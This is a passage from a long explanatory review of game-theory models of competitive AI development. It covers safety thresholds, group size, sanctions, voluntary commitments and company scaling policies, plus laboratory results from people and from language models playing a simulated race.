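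Companies that weigh their own options could still keep to the precautions. If five such companies all act safely and the risk is above 0.87, none has a reason to deviate, because doing so would lower its own expected payoff. But a deviator would lower its rivals' payoffs even more, to zero, so imitators would copy it. For a handful of competitors at high risk, the prediction therefore depends on whether companies compare their payoffs with their rivals' or with what they could have earned by acting differently.

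A larger population makes sense if companies learn from races other than their own. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes hundreds of AI races between companies or countries, for products that include marketing tools and military hardware. A developer could pick up habits from any of them. But these races differ in speed, risk and prize, whereas the model gives all of them the same values. The race that causes most concern, to build a uniquely powerful system, may also happen only once.

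The model also assumes that teams copy each other based on average payoffs, as if each race had been run many times. Real companies would not have that information. At a risk of 0.9, nine out of ten unsafe winners would lose everything, so an observer of a single race would most likely see an unsafe company collapse. It is not obvious that other companies would copy it.

As in the all-or-nothing game, the population may take too long to reach the predicted outcome. For 100 teams that race in groups of five, with a risk of 0.95, a prize worth 100 per round and β = 0.1, the small-mutation limit predicts safe development about 98 per cent of the time if only the prize is counted. But if all the teams start out unsafe, more than a million safe newcomers would fail, on average, before one took over.

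None of the studies discussed here estimates p_r or s for actual AI development. Han and colleagues say they use a model because data on the race are not easily available. They also note that the model doesn't account for the possibility that discovered violations would lengthen the race by reducing public trust in AI, or that a general AI would require combining the results of several races with different time scales. Cimpeanu and colleagues add that some developers have far more influence than others, so groups don't form at random.

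The risk at which safe development is selected also depends on which strategies a model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its opponent. In their two-player model, always-unsafe play is the most common at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the new strategy at 60 per cent and conditional safety at 90 per cent. Earlier race models often left the new strategy out, so they could not have predicted that it would be the most common at intermediate risk.

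*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that whether such models apply to real development depends on the conditions they represent. It adds that competition need not reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the race model, reliability has no market value because customers divide their spending by speed alone until misconduct is discovered. If safe products attracted more customers, the extra revenue would cover part of the cost of precautions, and all the thresholds in the long race would fall. In a short race the thresholds would hardly move, because the prize outweighs anything a company can earn from its customers along the way.

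## What would make safe AI development easier to sustain?

In a short race among five companies, imitation favours safety precautions only if skipping them carries a more than 94 per cent risk of a setback. This threshold depends on who competes with whom, the payoff from each choice and what the companies can promise one another before they start. Researchers have modelled changes to all three, mostly for two players at a time.

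### Smaller groups

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, ask when researchers can be expected to follow ethical guidelines for AI. They cite a survey that found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, most published since 2016. They also cite a study in which a code of ethics had almost no influence on people who work in technology. Following a guideline takes time and money, and the organisations that issue guidelines usually can't enforce them.

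The model adapts Santos and Pacheco's game about collective risk to a population of 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. Cooperating means following a norm, which costs a fraction c of a researcher's endowment. If too few members of a group follow it, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment, rather than all of it as in the original game. Researchers copy one another under the Fermi rule with a selection intensity of 5, and the mutation rate is 10 per cent.

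In the simulations, cooperation did better when following the norm reduced a player's payoff less, when groups were smaller, when a smaller share of each group had to follow the norm, and when the expected loss r·m was larger. Only this product matters, so a likely small loss can have the same effect as an unlikely large one.

The rule for comparing two uniform populations gives the same result as the simulations for cost, group size and loss. In a large population, universal adherence is risk-dominant if r·m exceeds N·c, so a lower cost, a smaller group or a larger loss favors it. The required share doesn't affect this condition, but it matters in the simulations because success there usually means a stable mixture, in which some researchers follow the norm and others don't.

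To compare universal defection with a mixture, one adds up the payoff advantage of cooperation only as far as the mixture. If a share y of the population follows the norm there, a large population with rare but continuing mutations favours the mixture when

r·m·P(y) > N·c·y,

where P(y) is the probability that a random group reaches the required number. The right-hand side is the total contribution of an average group. A less demanding norm needs fewer contributors, which lowers this total. If everyone must follow the norm, y and P(y) are both 1 and the condition is the old one. The table gives the highest cost at which a large population favours cooperation, in groups of ten with r·m = 0.5.

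| Members who must follow the norm | Comparing uniform populations | Comparing defection with the cooperative stable state | Share following the norm at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 7% | 63% |
| 8 | 5% | 5.2% | 93% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The required share therefore matters a lot when a few contributors are enough, but hardly at all when nearly everyone must contribute. The last row applies if a single careless laboratory could cause the harm.

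Smaller groups help under either comparison. When half the group must follow the norm, the highest cost at which the mixture wins is about 17 per cent of the endowment in groups of four, 7 per cent in groups of ten and 3.7 per cent in groups of 20. LaCroix and Mohseni explain that one person's contribution is more likely to decide the outcome in a small group. But their proof that every increase in group size hurts cooperation does not account for rounding. If half the group must contribute, a group of two needs one contributor and a group of three needs two. When 70 per cent of the population follows the norm, adding the third member raises the chance that one person's contribution is decisive from 30 to 42 per cent.

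(The formula for average payoffs in their appendix also contains an error. Its weights add up to a strategy's share of the population instead of 1, which would favour whichever strategy is more common. The table uses weights that add up to 1. LaCroix and Mohseni's account of groups with a single member fits only this version, but the exact boundaries in their charts may depend on which one they simulated.)

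They conclude that agreements should target small, independent groups, such as individual laboratories or professional organisations. Members of these groups share a norm and do not compete with each other for a prize. Dividing a large laboratory into smaller units for an ethics agreement does not change the number of companies in the race. If the units became separate companies, there would be more competitors, and the risk would have to be higher before imitation favoured precautions.

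As with regional climate agreements, small groups have an advantage only against harms that a group can largely avert by itself, such as a department's loss of reputation or funding.

LaCroix and Mohseni apply their results to a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states. They suggest a shared framework whose details each state fills in, starting with a few demands that are easy to meet. They also recommend voluntary participation, because people who choose to join are more likely to meet others who cooperate. That advice goes beyond their simulations, in which groups form at random.

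The losses r and m in the model are perceived losses, and LaCroix and Mohseni suspect that overstating them does less harm than understating them. But imitation depends on how well others are doing. If a feared loss never occurs, researchers who ignored the norm will have done better than those who followed it, and others will notice this before long if warnings are all that support the norm.

### Unequal influence

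In the race model, any two teams are usually equally likely to meet. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed the teams on networks, where each team races against its neighbours and copies only them. Each race is between two teams, and every team either always takes precautions or never does.

On a square lattice, where every team has four neighbours, the results hardly differed from those for random pairs. Unsafe development became much less common on scale-free networks, where most teams have few links and a few hubs have very many. The reduction was larger when a team's neighbours tended to be linked to each other. In a short race, this moved the population towards safety over much of the dilemma zone.

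The payoffs suggest why hubs matter. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner, the speed advantage s is 1.5 and the risk of a setback is 50 per cent. An unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbours expects 1,500 per round from its races. Its neighbours see this and copy it, and once they are all unsafe, the hub expects only 750. A safe hub whose neighbours have copied it expects 1,000. Hubs tend to end up surrounded by imitators, so competition between hubs resembles a comparison between a safe industry and an unsafe one, in which the safe industry earns more at any risk above 33 per cent.

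This effect depends on adding up the payoffs from all of a team's races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's total by its number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as for random pairs. Adding up payoffs is reasonable if observers are impressed by a company's total profits. But if each additional race needs its own staff and investment, observers would look at returns relative to effort, so dividing is more reasonable.

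Cimpeanu and colleagues also converted some teams to permanently safe development, starting with the hubs, which had the most links. In the dilemma zone of a short race, converting the hubs sharply increased safety among the other teams, while converting moderately connected teams added less. In the innovation zone, at a risk of 10 per cent, the same policy reduced unsafe development only gradually. In a population without hubs, converting 10 per cent of the teams had very little effect.

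Hubs were less helpful in a long race, where they preferred unsafe development whether or not it was better for the group. But making the largest hub, one team in a thousand, permanently safe was enough in most runs to make the whole population safe, even where the developers would have earned more from unsafe development.

Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers and even encourage diversity in the network. The first suggestion requires knowing who copies whom, and they have no such data on AI companies. The second is more dangerous than their short-race results suggest, because a population that follows its hubs also follows them when they are reckless. We can't tell from either suggestion what would happen if five hubs competed in the same race, because every race in the network has only two teams.

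### Sanctions and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) change the payoffs in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* by letting teams affect one another's speed. A sanctioning team always takes precautions. If its rival skips them, the sanctioning team slows the rival by d from the next round on, but also slows itself by e. In practice, this could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarding team instead speeds up safe rivals, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

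The race is short, with two teams, and the safe speed is 1. If a sanction costs the sanctioning team as much speed as it costs the rival (d = e), the sanctioning strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe development in a long enough race to the prize when

p_r > 1 - 1/(3s - 2d),

provided that d is smaller than s. If d is at least s, the unsafe team stops altogether and the condition becomes p_r > 1 - 1/s, the level above which safety is collectively better. The table shows the thresholds for s = 1.5.

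| Speed lost by each team | Sanctioning strategy risk-dominant above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

A strong sanction can thus eliminate the whole dilemma zone even if it hurts the sanctioning team as much as its target. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher much less than the target. The difference arises because a safe team with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it gives up very little by slowing down.

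A sanction with d = e below 1.5 delays the unsafe team's victory but doesn't prevent it. The delay lowers the prize per round. If teams counted their earnings per race instead, the delay would barely reduce the unsafe team's earnings in a short race, and the threshold would stay at 0.67 until the sanction was strong enough to stop the race. Partial sanctions therefore help only if delay reduces the winner's earnings.

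Sanctions that slow the sanctioning team only a little can do more, but they can also suppress unsafe development that would benefit the developers. This happens when d - e exceeds s - 1, so that the sanctioning team overtakes its rival. With d = 1 and e = 0.3, for example, the sanctioning team's speed becomes 0.7 and its rival's 0.5. In units of the prize per round, the sanctioning strategy's two payoffs add up to 1.2 and the unsafe strategy's to at most 0.75, even with no risk of a setback. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, again without counting harm to outsiders.

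Sanctioning teams may not stay common once they have taken over. When no unsafe teams are left, they behave exactly like safe teams that never sanction anyone, so those teams can replace them by chance. Unsafe teams can then invade again. Where the sanctioning strategy is risk-dominant within the dilemma zone, the population therefore tends to cycle from unsafe teams to sanctioning teams to safe teams that don't sanction, and back to unsafe teams. Sanctions there reduce unsafe development but don't eliminate it.

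Rewards face a similar problem in a more severe form. If a rewarding team speeds up a safe rival by d and slows itself by e, it is risk-dominant over unsafe development when

p_r > 1 - (1 + d - e)/(3s).

A reward improves on ordinary safe development only if d exceeds e, whereas a sanction can help even when it sets both teams back equally. A safe team that gives no rewards also wins every race against a rewarding team, because it receives help without giving any. Rewarding teams therefore remain rare, but they can help safe development replace unsafe development before they disappear.

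In the simulations, sanctions usually reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better when they took a lot from the giver but were very effective, as with e = 1.5 and d = 3, where the rewarding strategy is risk-dominant above a risk of 0.44. At low risk, rewards never caused over-regulation, because safe teams replaced the rewarding ones and were soon replaced by unsafe teams. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and sanctions once there is good evidence that it is high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

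With more than two teams, the effect of a sanction depends on how many rivals it can stop. If a single sanctioning team can bring every unsafe rival to a halt, unsafe teams win only when there is no sanctioning team in the group. By the sum rule, the threshold is then 1 - 1/s, or 0.33 at s = 1.5, for any number of teams. If sanctions can stop a lone violator but not two or more, the threshold becomes

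p_r > 1 - 1/[s·N·(H_N - 1)],

where H_N is again 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. For two teams this is still 0.33, but for five it is 0.90, hardly better than the 0.94 without sanctions. A result for two teams can therefore greatly overstate what the same sanction would achieve in a larger race.

Dividing the prize differently would also change the payoffs. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, developers would promise to share a large part of any exceptional profits with society. In the short-race formulas, sharing the prize doesn't change the thresholds, because it reduces the prize for safe and unsafe winners by the same proportion. It would matter only if the remaining prize were no longer large compared with the income from each round.

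Sharing the prize among the competitors does change the thresholds, because a safe team that loses then receives something. Suppose that a fraction f of the prize goes to all N teams in equal parts, and that a setback doesn't affect money received from others. Safety is then risk-dominant if

p_r > 1 - 1/(s·[(1-f)·N·H_N + f]).

For five teams, sharing half the prize lowers the threshold only from 0.94 to 0.89, and sharing 90 per cent lowers it to 0.67. Competitors would therefore have to give up most of the prize before imitation favoured safety at moderate risks.

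### Promises with penalties

A general sanction on unsafe development requires someone to know when the risk is high enough to justify the sanction. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes penalties only for teams that break a promise to be safe. Before a race between two teams, each can offer to commit to safety in every round, and the agreement takes effect if both accept. A team that refuses may develop unsafely without a penalty.

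In the model, a team using the central strategy signs an agreement to develop safely, keeps its promise if its rival also signs, and sanctions a rival that cheats. If the rival refuses to sign, the team develops unsafely. Other teams sign and cheat, refuse and develop unsafely, refuse but develop safely, or sign and comply but never sanction cheats.

The option to refuse helps because signing then has a higher payoff than refusing exactly when a safe industry earns more than an unsafe one, which in the short race means a risk above 1 - 1/s. Two honest signers both develop safely, whereas an honest signer and an open refuser both develop unsafely and expect the same payoff. At s = 1.5, ignoring the cost of making commitments, honest signers are risk-dominant over open refusers when the risk is above 0.33, and refusers are risk-dominant when it is below. This removes both the dilemma zone and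 over-regulation without anyone having to estimate the risk.

A conditionally safe team can't achieve this in a short race, because it learns of its rival's choice only after falling behind. With the commitment, it learns the rival's intention before the race begins, if the rival is honest.

The penalties are necessary because some signers are dishonest. If honest signers never sanction anyone, these cheats have the same advantage over them as any unsafe team has over a safe one, and the risk threshold returns to 0.78. With a sanction that slows both teams by 1, honest signers are risk-dominant over cheats when the risk is above 0.60. If the sanction slows the cheat by 1 and the honest team by only 0.3, honest signers are risk-dominant at every level of risk.

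Han and colleagues simulated both sanctions in a population of 100 with β = 1. Under both, open refusers prevailed at low risk and safe development prevailed at high risk. When the sanction was less burdensome to impose, commitments mainly prevented over-regulation, because refusers could develop unsafely without being slowed. When it was more burdensome, commitments mainly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone, though some cheats survived. Results were similar at β = 0.1 and β = 10.

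(At high risk, Han and colleagues report that the most common teams are those that act safely without signing. The payoffs as they define them point to honest signers instead, since these develop unsafely against anyone who hasn't signed and so win the prize unless they suffer a setback. Development within the population is safe in either case.)

Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats in place of the rivals. Without the option to refuse, an institution that slowed every unsafe team again caused over-regulation. At s = 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to remove the entire speed advantage, which makes unsafe development unattractive at any positive risk. The model leaves out the cost of running such an institution. It also assumes that cheating is always detected after one round, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has skipped an internal safety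 test.

Han and colleagues left agreements among more than two teams to future work, but the sum rule gives a first answer. If an agreement takes effect only when all N teams sign, and a team loses nothing by signing one that fails, then signing changes a team's payoff only when all its rivals have signed. In that case, signing raises the payoff if p_r exceeds 1 - 1/s. Honest signers are therefore risk-dominant over open refusers above the same threshold for every N, so adding competitors no longer raises the risk at which safety is selected.

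They do make the agreement harder to reach. If half the population signs, all four of a team's rivals in a five-team race will be signers only about 6 per cent of the time. Signing gives almost no advantage until it is already common, so its early spread depends largely on chance. If one of five signers can cheat without consequences, the threshold against cheats returns to 0.94.

An agreement that takes effect with fewer than N signatures would be easier to reach but would give its members little protection, because in the short race one unsafe outsider is enough to take the prize from all the safe teams. To be useful, such an agreement would need something else, such as customers who prefer safe products or sanctions that also reach outsiders.

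*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers of advanced AI, describes four arrangements that differ in these respects. In each, developers pause certain activities when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure encourages it. In the second, developers agree to pause under certain conditions. The third is a stricter agreement in which a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty. The agreement with an auditor comes closest to the commitment model because developers learn about one another's conduct. A legal duty removes the option to refuse, which Han and colleagues found protects against over-regulation.

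### Company commitments in 2026

Some AI companies have made promises that depend on what their competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in the 8 July version. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company, says earlier versions also allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. In September, ANI reported, Anthropic's chief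 executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

These promises resemble the conditional strategies in the models, but none of the studies discussed here fits a model to them. The commitment model assumes reliable knowledge of whether a rival is keeping its word, which outside evaluators could supply. A promise to pause only with a significant lead works differently from an agreement that all sign. It protects the company from losing the race by pausing, but at most one company can be well ahead of all the others at any time. If every company adopted the same condition, the leader might pause until its lead had shrunk, while its competitors carried on.

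## Do people and language models behave as these models predict?

According to the sum rule, a benefit large enough to make cooperation risk-dominant among two players can be far too small among fifteen. Economists have tested the effect of group size in laboratory coordination games since about 1990, and their results broadly support this prediction. Experiments on the AI race itself are much more recent, and nearly all have only two players.

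### Pairs and large groups

The best-known laboratory test is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design and results in detail. In each round, every participant chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The payoff in dollars was

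0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) - 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses an effort of 7, and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. If one person chooses 1 and the rest choose 7, that person gets $0.70 and the others get $0.10. Any outcome in which all choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort. In nearly all sessions, participants found out only the lowest effort anyone had chosen after each round.

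The table shows what happened in groups of 14 to 16 and in pairs drawn from the same participants.

| Setting | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large group, first ten rounds | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Large group, cost removed | None | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by round five |
| Large group, cost restored | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
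| Fixed pairs | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

The second row suggests that participants understood the game, because they chose the highest effort as soon as it was free. But having coordinated on the best outcome didn't help them do so once effort was costly again.

The experiment fits the all-or-nothing game closely. For any two effort levels that differ by d, choosing the higher one costs 10d cents and brings 20d cents if everyone else does the same, so v = 2c. For pairs in a large population, this is exactly the borderline of risk dominance under every definition compared earlier. For groups of 14 to 16, the sum rule requires a benefit of at least 14c. The rule therefore predicts low effort in the large groups and no strong tendency in pairs with changing partners, and the experiment found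 both.

Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a group of 15, a player who thinks each of the other 14 will independently choose 7 with a probability of 95 per cent would still expect to earn more by choosing 1, because the chance that all 14 choose 7 is about 49 per cent.

These results count against two of the criteria. Payoff dominance selects the highest effort in groups of any size. The product of deviation losses gives a tie at v = 2c, again regardless of size, so it can't explain why large groups collapsed and changing pairs did not. The other criteria agree with the data because a benefit of 2c is below all their thresholds for large groups. The experiment therefore supports an effect of group size, but doesn't show whether the required benefit rises in proportion to N, as under the sum rule, or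 doubles with each extra player, as under the rule based on basin size.

It doesn't show that participants imitated each other either. When the group is the whole population, imitation favours low effort whatever the benefit, because the person who chooses the lowest effort always earns the most. Crawford notes that evolutionary stability predicts much of what participants did, but argues that the full explanation has to be learning. In his account, people used earlier rounds to forecast what the others would do, and their uncertainty made high effort seem too risky in a large group.

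Fixed pairs did much better than the large-population rule suggests. Someone who keeps the same partner can choose high effort now to encourage the partner to choose high effort later, which the models with random groups don't account for. A few AI companies that face each other for years resemble fixed pairs in this respect, although there are more than two of them and their choices are harder to observe.

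In a related experiment by the same economists, groups of nine played a game in which the payoff depended on the median effort instead of the minimum. Everyone earned more when the median was higher, but lost money by choosing an effort far from it. With three minor exceptions, every group settled on its first-round median within five or ten rounds. By the large-population sum rule, each effort level in this game is risk-dominant over every lower one, but the groups did not move to higher levels. The exact condition gives a tie when the nine players are the whole population, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the rule. It does show how much the outcome of a short experiment depends on where each group starts.

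Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), who ran a ten-round version of the minimum-effort game, report that earlier studies typically found lower effort in larger groups. Other experiments have tested ways to escape the low-effort equilibrium. In one, two groups played side by side, and only the group with the higher minimum effort received its payoffs. These competing groups coordinated more efficiently than groups that played alone. Competition has the opposite effect in the AI race because the prize goes to whoever skips the precautions.

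### Tests of the selection criteria

In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) had participants choose between a sure amount of money and a risky option that paid more if enough others in their group also took it. They varied the share of the group that had to take the risky option. The sure amount at which a participant switched between the two measured how much the risky option was worth to that person.

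The best reply to the participants' actual choices was close to the solution of the global game, which gives equal weight to every possible number of cooperating co-players. Someone who applied the sum rule would therefore have done well against these participants, though they did not follow it exactly. Most of them were too pessimistic about success when only a small share of players had to take part, and too optimistic when a large share did.

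*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combines data from eight earlier two-player stag hunt experiments with data from a new one. Participants hunted stag more often when stag was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose stag. The share of stag hunters rose with the size of stag's basin of attraction.

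For pairs in a large population, basin size and the invasion criterion always agree, so the finding doesn't favour one over the other. The finding does show that behaviour changes gradually with the tipping point rather than switching abruptly when it passes one half. Testing the two criteria against each other requires larger groups, where cooperation can be risk-dominant by the invasion criterion and still have the smaller basin.

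An experiment on climate cooperation includes a case of this kind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40, which they could keep or pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group collected less than €120, there was a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that everyone would lose the money they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

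Suppose, for simplicity, that each player gives either €20 or nothing, so the target is met only if all six give. Each player then keeps €20. If nobody gives, each expects €36 when the risk of loss is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. Only at 90 per cent is this a coordination game in which everyone is better off if all give. At that risk, giving raises a player's expected payoff by €16 if the other five all give and lowers it by €2 in each of the five other cases. These differences sum to €6, which is positive, so giving is risk-dominant in a large population. But the tipping point is at about 64 per cent of players giving, so giving has the smaller basin of attraction.

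Five of the ten groups succeeded where the two criteria disagree, which is weak evidence for either one. The evidence is further weakened because participants could give intermediate amounts and react to one another from round to round. The experiment supports the broader prediction that a high risk helps cooperation. But the low-risk groups had no financial reason to reach the target, so their failure is not evidence that groups choose the risk-dominant outcome over a better one.

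### What happens when two people race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the AI race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a single race against one other person. The race had an uncertain length and used the rules that Pham and colleagues later extended to more companies. Unsafe development moved a company 1.5 steps per round instead of one. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

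Only a company that won or tied for first place could suffer a setback. The risk again rose in proportion to the company's share of unsafe rounds, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the experiment. Each player could see the other's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

The round payoffs were the same as in the earlier two-team example with b = 4, so within a single round unsafe development is always better. Two unsafe companies also earn more than two safe ones, so a single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Only the accumulated risk can make safety worthwhile. The table gives the expected payoff of a whole race, where p is the maximum risk.

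| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6·(1-p) | 68·(1-p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that this is a coordination game if p lies between about 52 and 92 per cent. Unsafe development is better below that range and safe development is better above it, whatever the rival does. Safe development becomes risk-dominant by the sum rule when p reaches about 66 per cent.

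Two of the three versions lie on opposite sides of that threshold. Both are coordination games, but unsafe development is risk-dominant at 60 per cent and safe development is risk-dominant at 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, which the criterion also predicts.

Participants did not develop more safely when the maximum risk was higher. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 55.8 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. The other registered hypothesis was also not supported. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often they developed unsafely.

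At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the share of unsafe choices was higher, at 64.0 per cent. But the researchers added this version later, after seeing that people did not behave as their earlier model predicted. Its participants were also more often from South Africa, at about 69 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. The differences between risk levels are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

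### Why conditional strategies change the prediction

The lack of a difference between 60 and 90 per cent is evidence against using the two-strategy criterion to predict how people behave in their first race. It is weaker evidence against the evolutionary theory, partly because people could mix safe and unsafe choices.

Besides the two fixed strategies, the model that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse includes conditional safety and the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

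With these additions, everyone playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. A player who starts unsafe and then copies a rival that always plays safe gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead. Only one of the nine rounds is unsafe, so the risk of a setback is 10 per cent, and the player's expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

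Universal unsafe development stops being an equilibrium at 90 per cent too. Two players who are always unsafe tie, and each expects 6.8 points. A conditionally safe player who meets an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it never wins the prize but never faces a setback. It earns about 17 points, so a player with an unsafe rival does better by being conditionally safe than by always being unsafe.

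When all four strategies are available, only one kind of behaviour is an equilibrium at each tested level. At 10 and 60 per cent it is unsafe play, either from a player who is always unsafe or from one who starts unsafe and then copies. At 90 per cent it is conditional safety. So accumulated risk makes the race a coordination game if players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe, but not at the tested levels if they can choose among all four strategies.

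This larger model makes the failure of the registered hypothesis harder to explain, because people did not come close to either of the model's predictions. With strong selection (β = 2) and a mutation rate of 2 per cent, it predicts unsafe development 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and about 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent.

The model fits best with a mutation rate of 5 per cent and β = 0.01. At that selection intensity, a learner has only a 62 per cent chance of copying a role model who earned 50 points more, compared with 50 per cent if payoffs had no influence. For a population of 100, the mutation rate is far above the level at which everyone would use the same strategy nearly all the time.

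A good fit under these conditions is weak evidence of selection. If all four strategies are equally common, the model produces unsafe development exactly half the time at every risk level, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" turns each strategy into another of the four. The observed rates of 56 to 64 per cent are close to this, so a model with nearly random behaviour was bound to come fairly near the data. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after looking at the results. The data are compatible with weak imitation of successful strategies, but the fit can't establish that anyone imitated.

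### Reacting to the rival

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move: the odds that a participant would develop unsafely were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so as after a safe move.

Part of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. Players in a generally reckless pair will often see unsafe moves and often make them, even if they aren't reacting to each other. In the registered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable regression and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual level.

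The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players have just developed safely, being one step further ahead is associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. The p-value is 0.048, but it rises to 0.11 if the regression leaves out the participant's first move. Among participants who have just developed unsafely, those further ahead are estimated to be more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these patterns as associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

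If people do respond to their rival's last move, this supports including conditional strategies in race models. It also gives some support to the idea behind safety commitments, which is that knowing a rival will be safe makes safety more attractive. But the experiment did not test commitments, inspections or penalties.

The design also differs from the evolutionary model in what participants could learn. Each took part in only one race, saw the results of only one rival, and found out at the end whether a setback had occurred, so they couldn't watch a population of racers and copy those who did well. Participants who didn't realise how much they stood to lose from unsafe development at 90 per cent could not correct the mistake in a later race.

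### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared their choices with the human data. Two models are from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google's Gemini Flash series, and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Each model played in 60 company roles, against copies of itself.

The table shows how often people and five of the language models chose unsafe development at each maximum risk. The first row gives the prediction of the four-strategy model with strong selection. The human figures exclude the first round.

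| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy model, β = 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of these five language models showed the sharp change between 60 and 90 per cent that the evolutionary model predicts. The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the OpenAI models hardly responded to it.

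Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, from developing unsafely in almost every round at a maximum risk of 10 per cent to almost never doing so at 90 per cent. Its unsafe rate across all three risk levels was 33 per cent over the first five rounds, which suggests that it was almost always safe at 60 per cent too. This fits a switch at about 13 per cent, where safe development becomes better for both companies, rather than at the risk-dominance threshold of 66 per cent. One possible reason is that two copies of one model can reach the outcome that is better for both more easily than two strangers can, but the study does not test this.

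GPT-5.4-nano and people acted unsafely at similar rates in the first five rounds, 54 and 56 per cent, but they responded to different information. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's decisions to see which information best predicted the next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

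People also varied much more than the language models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into groups of similar sequences and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Evolutionary models need variation for selection to act on, and a population of identical language models would supply far less of it than a population of people.

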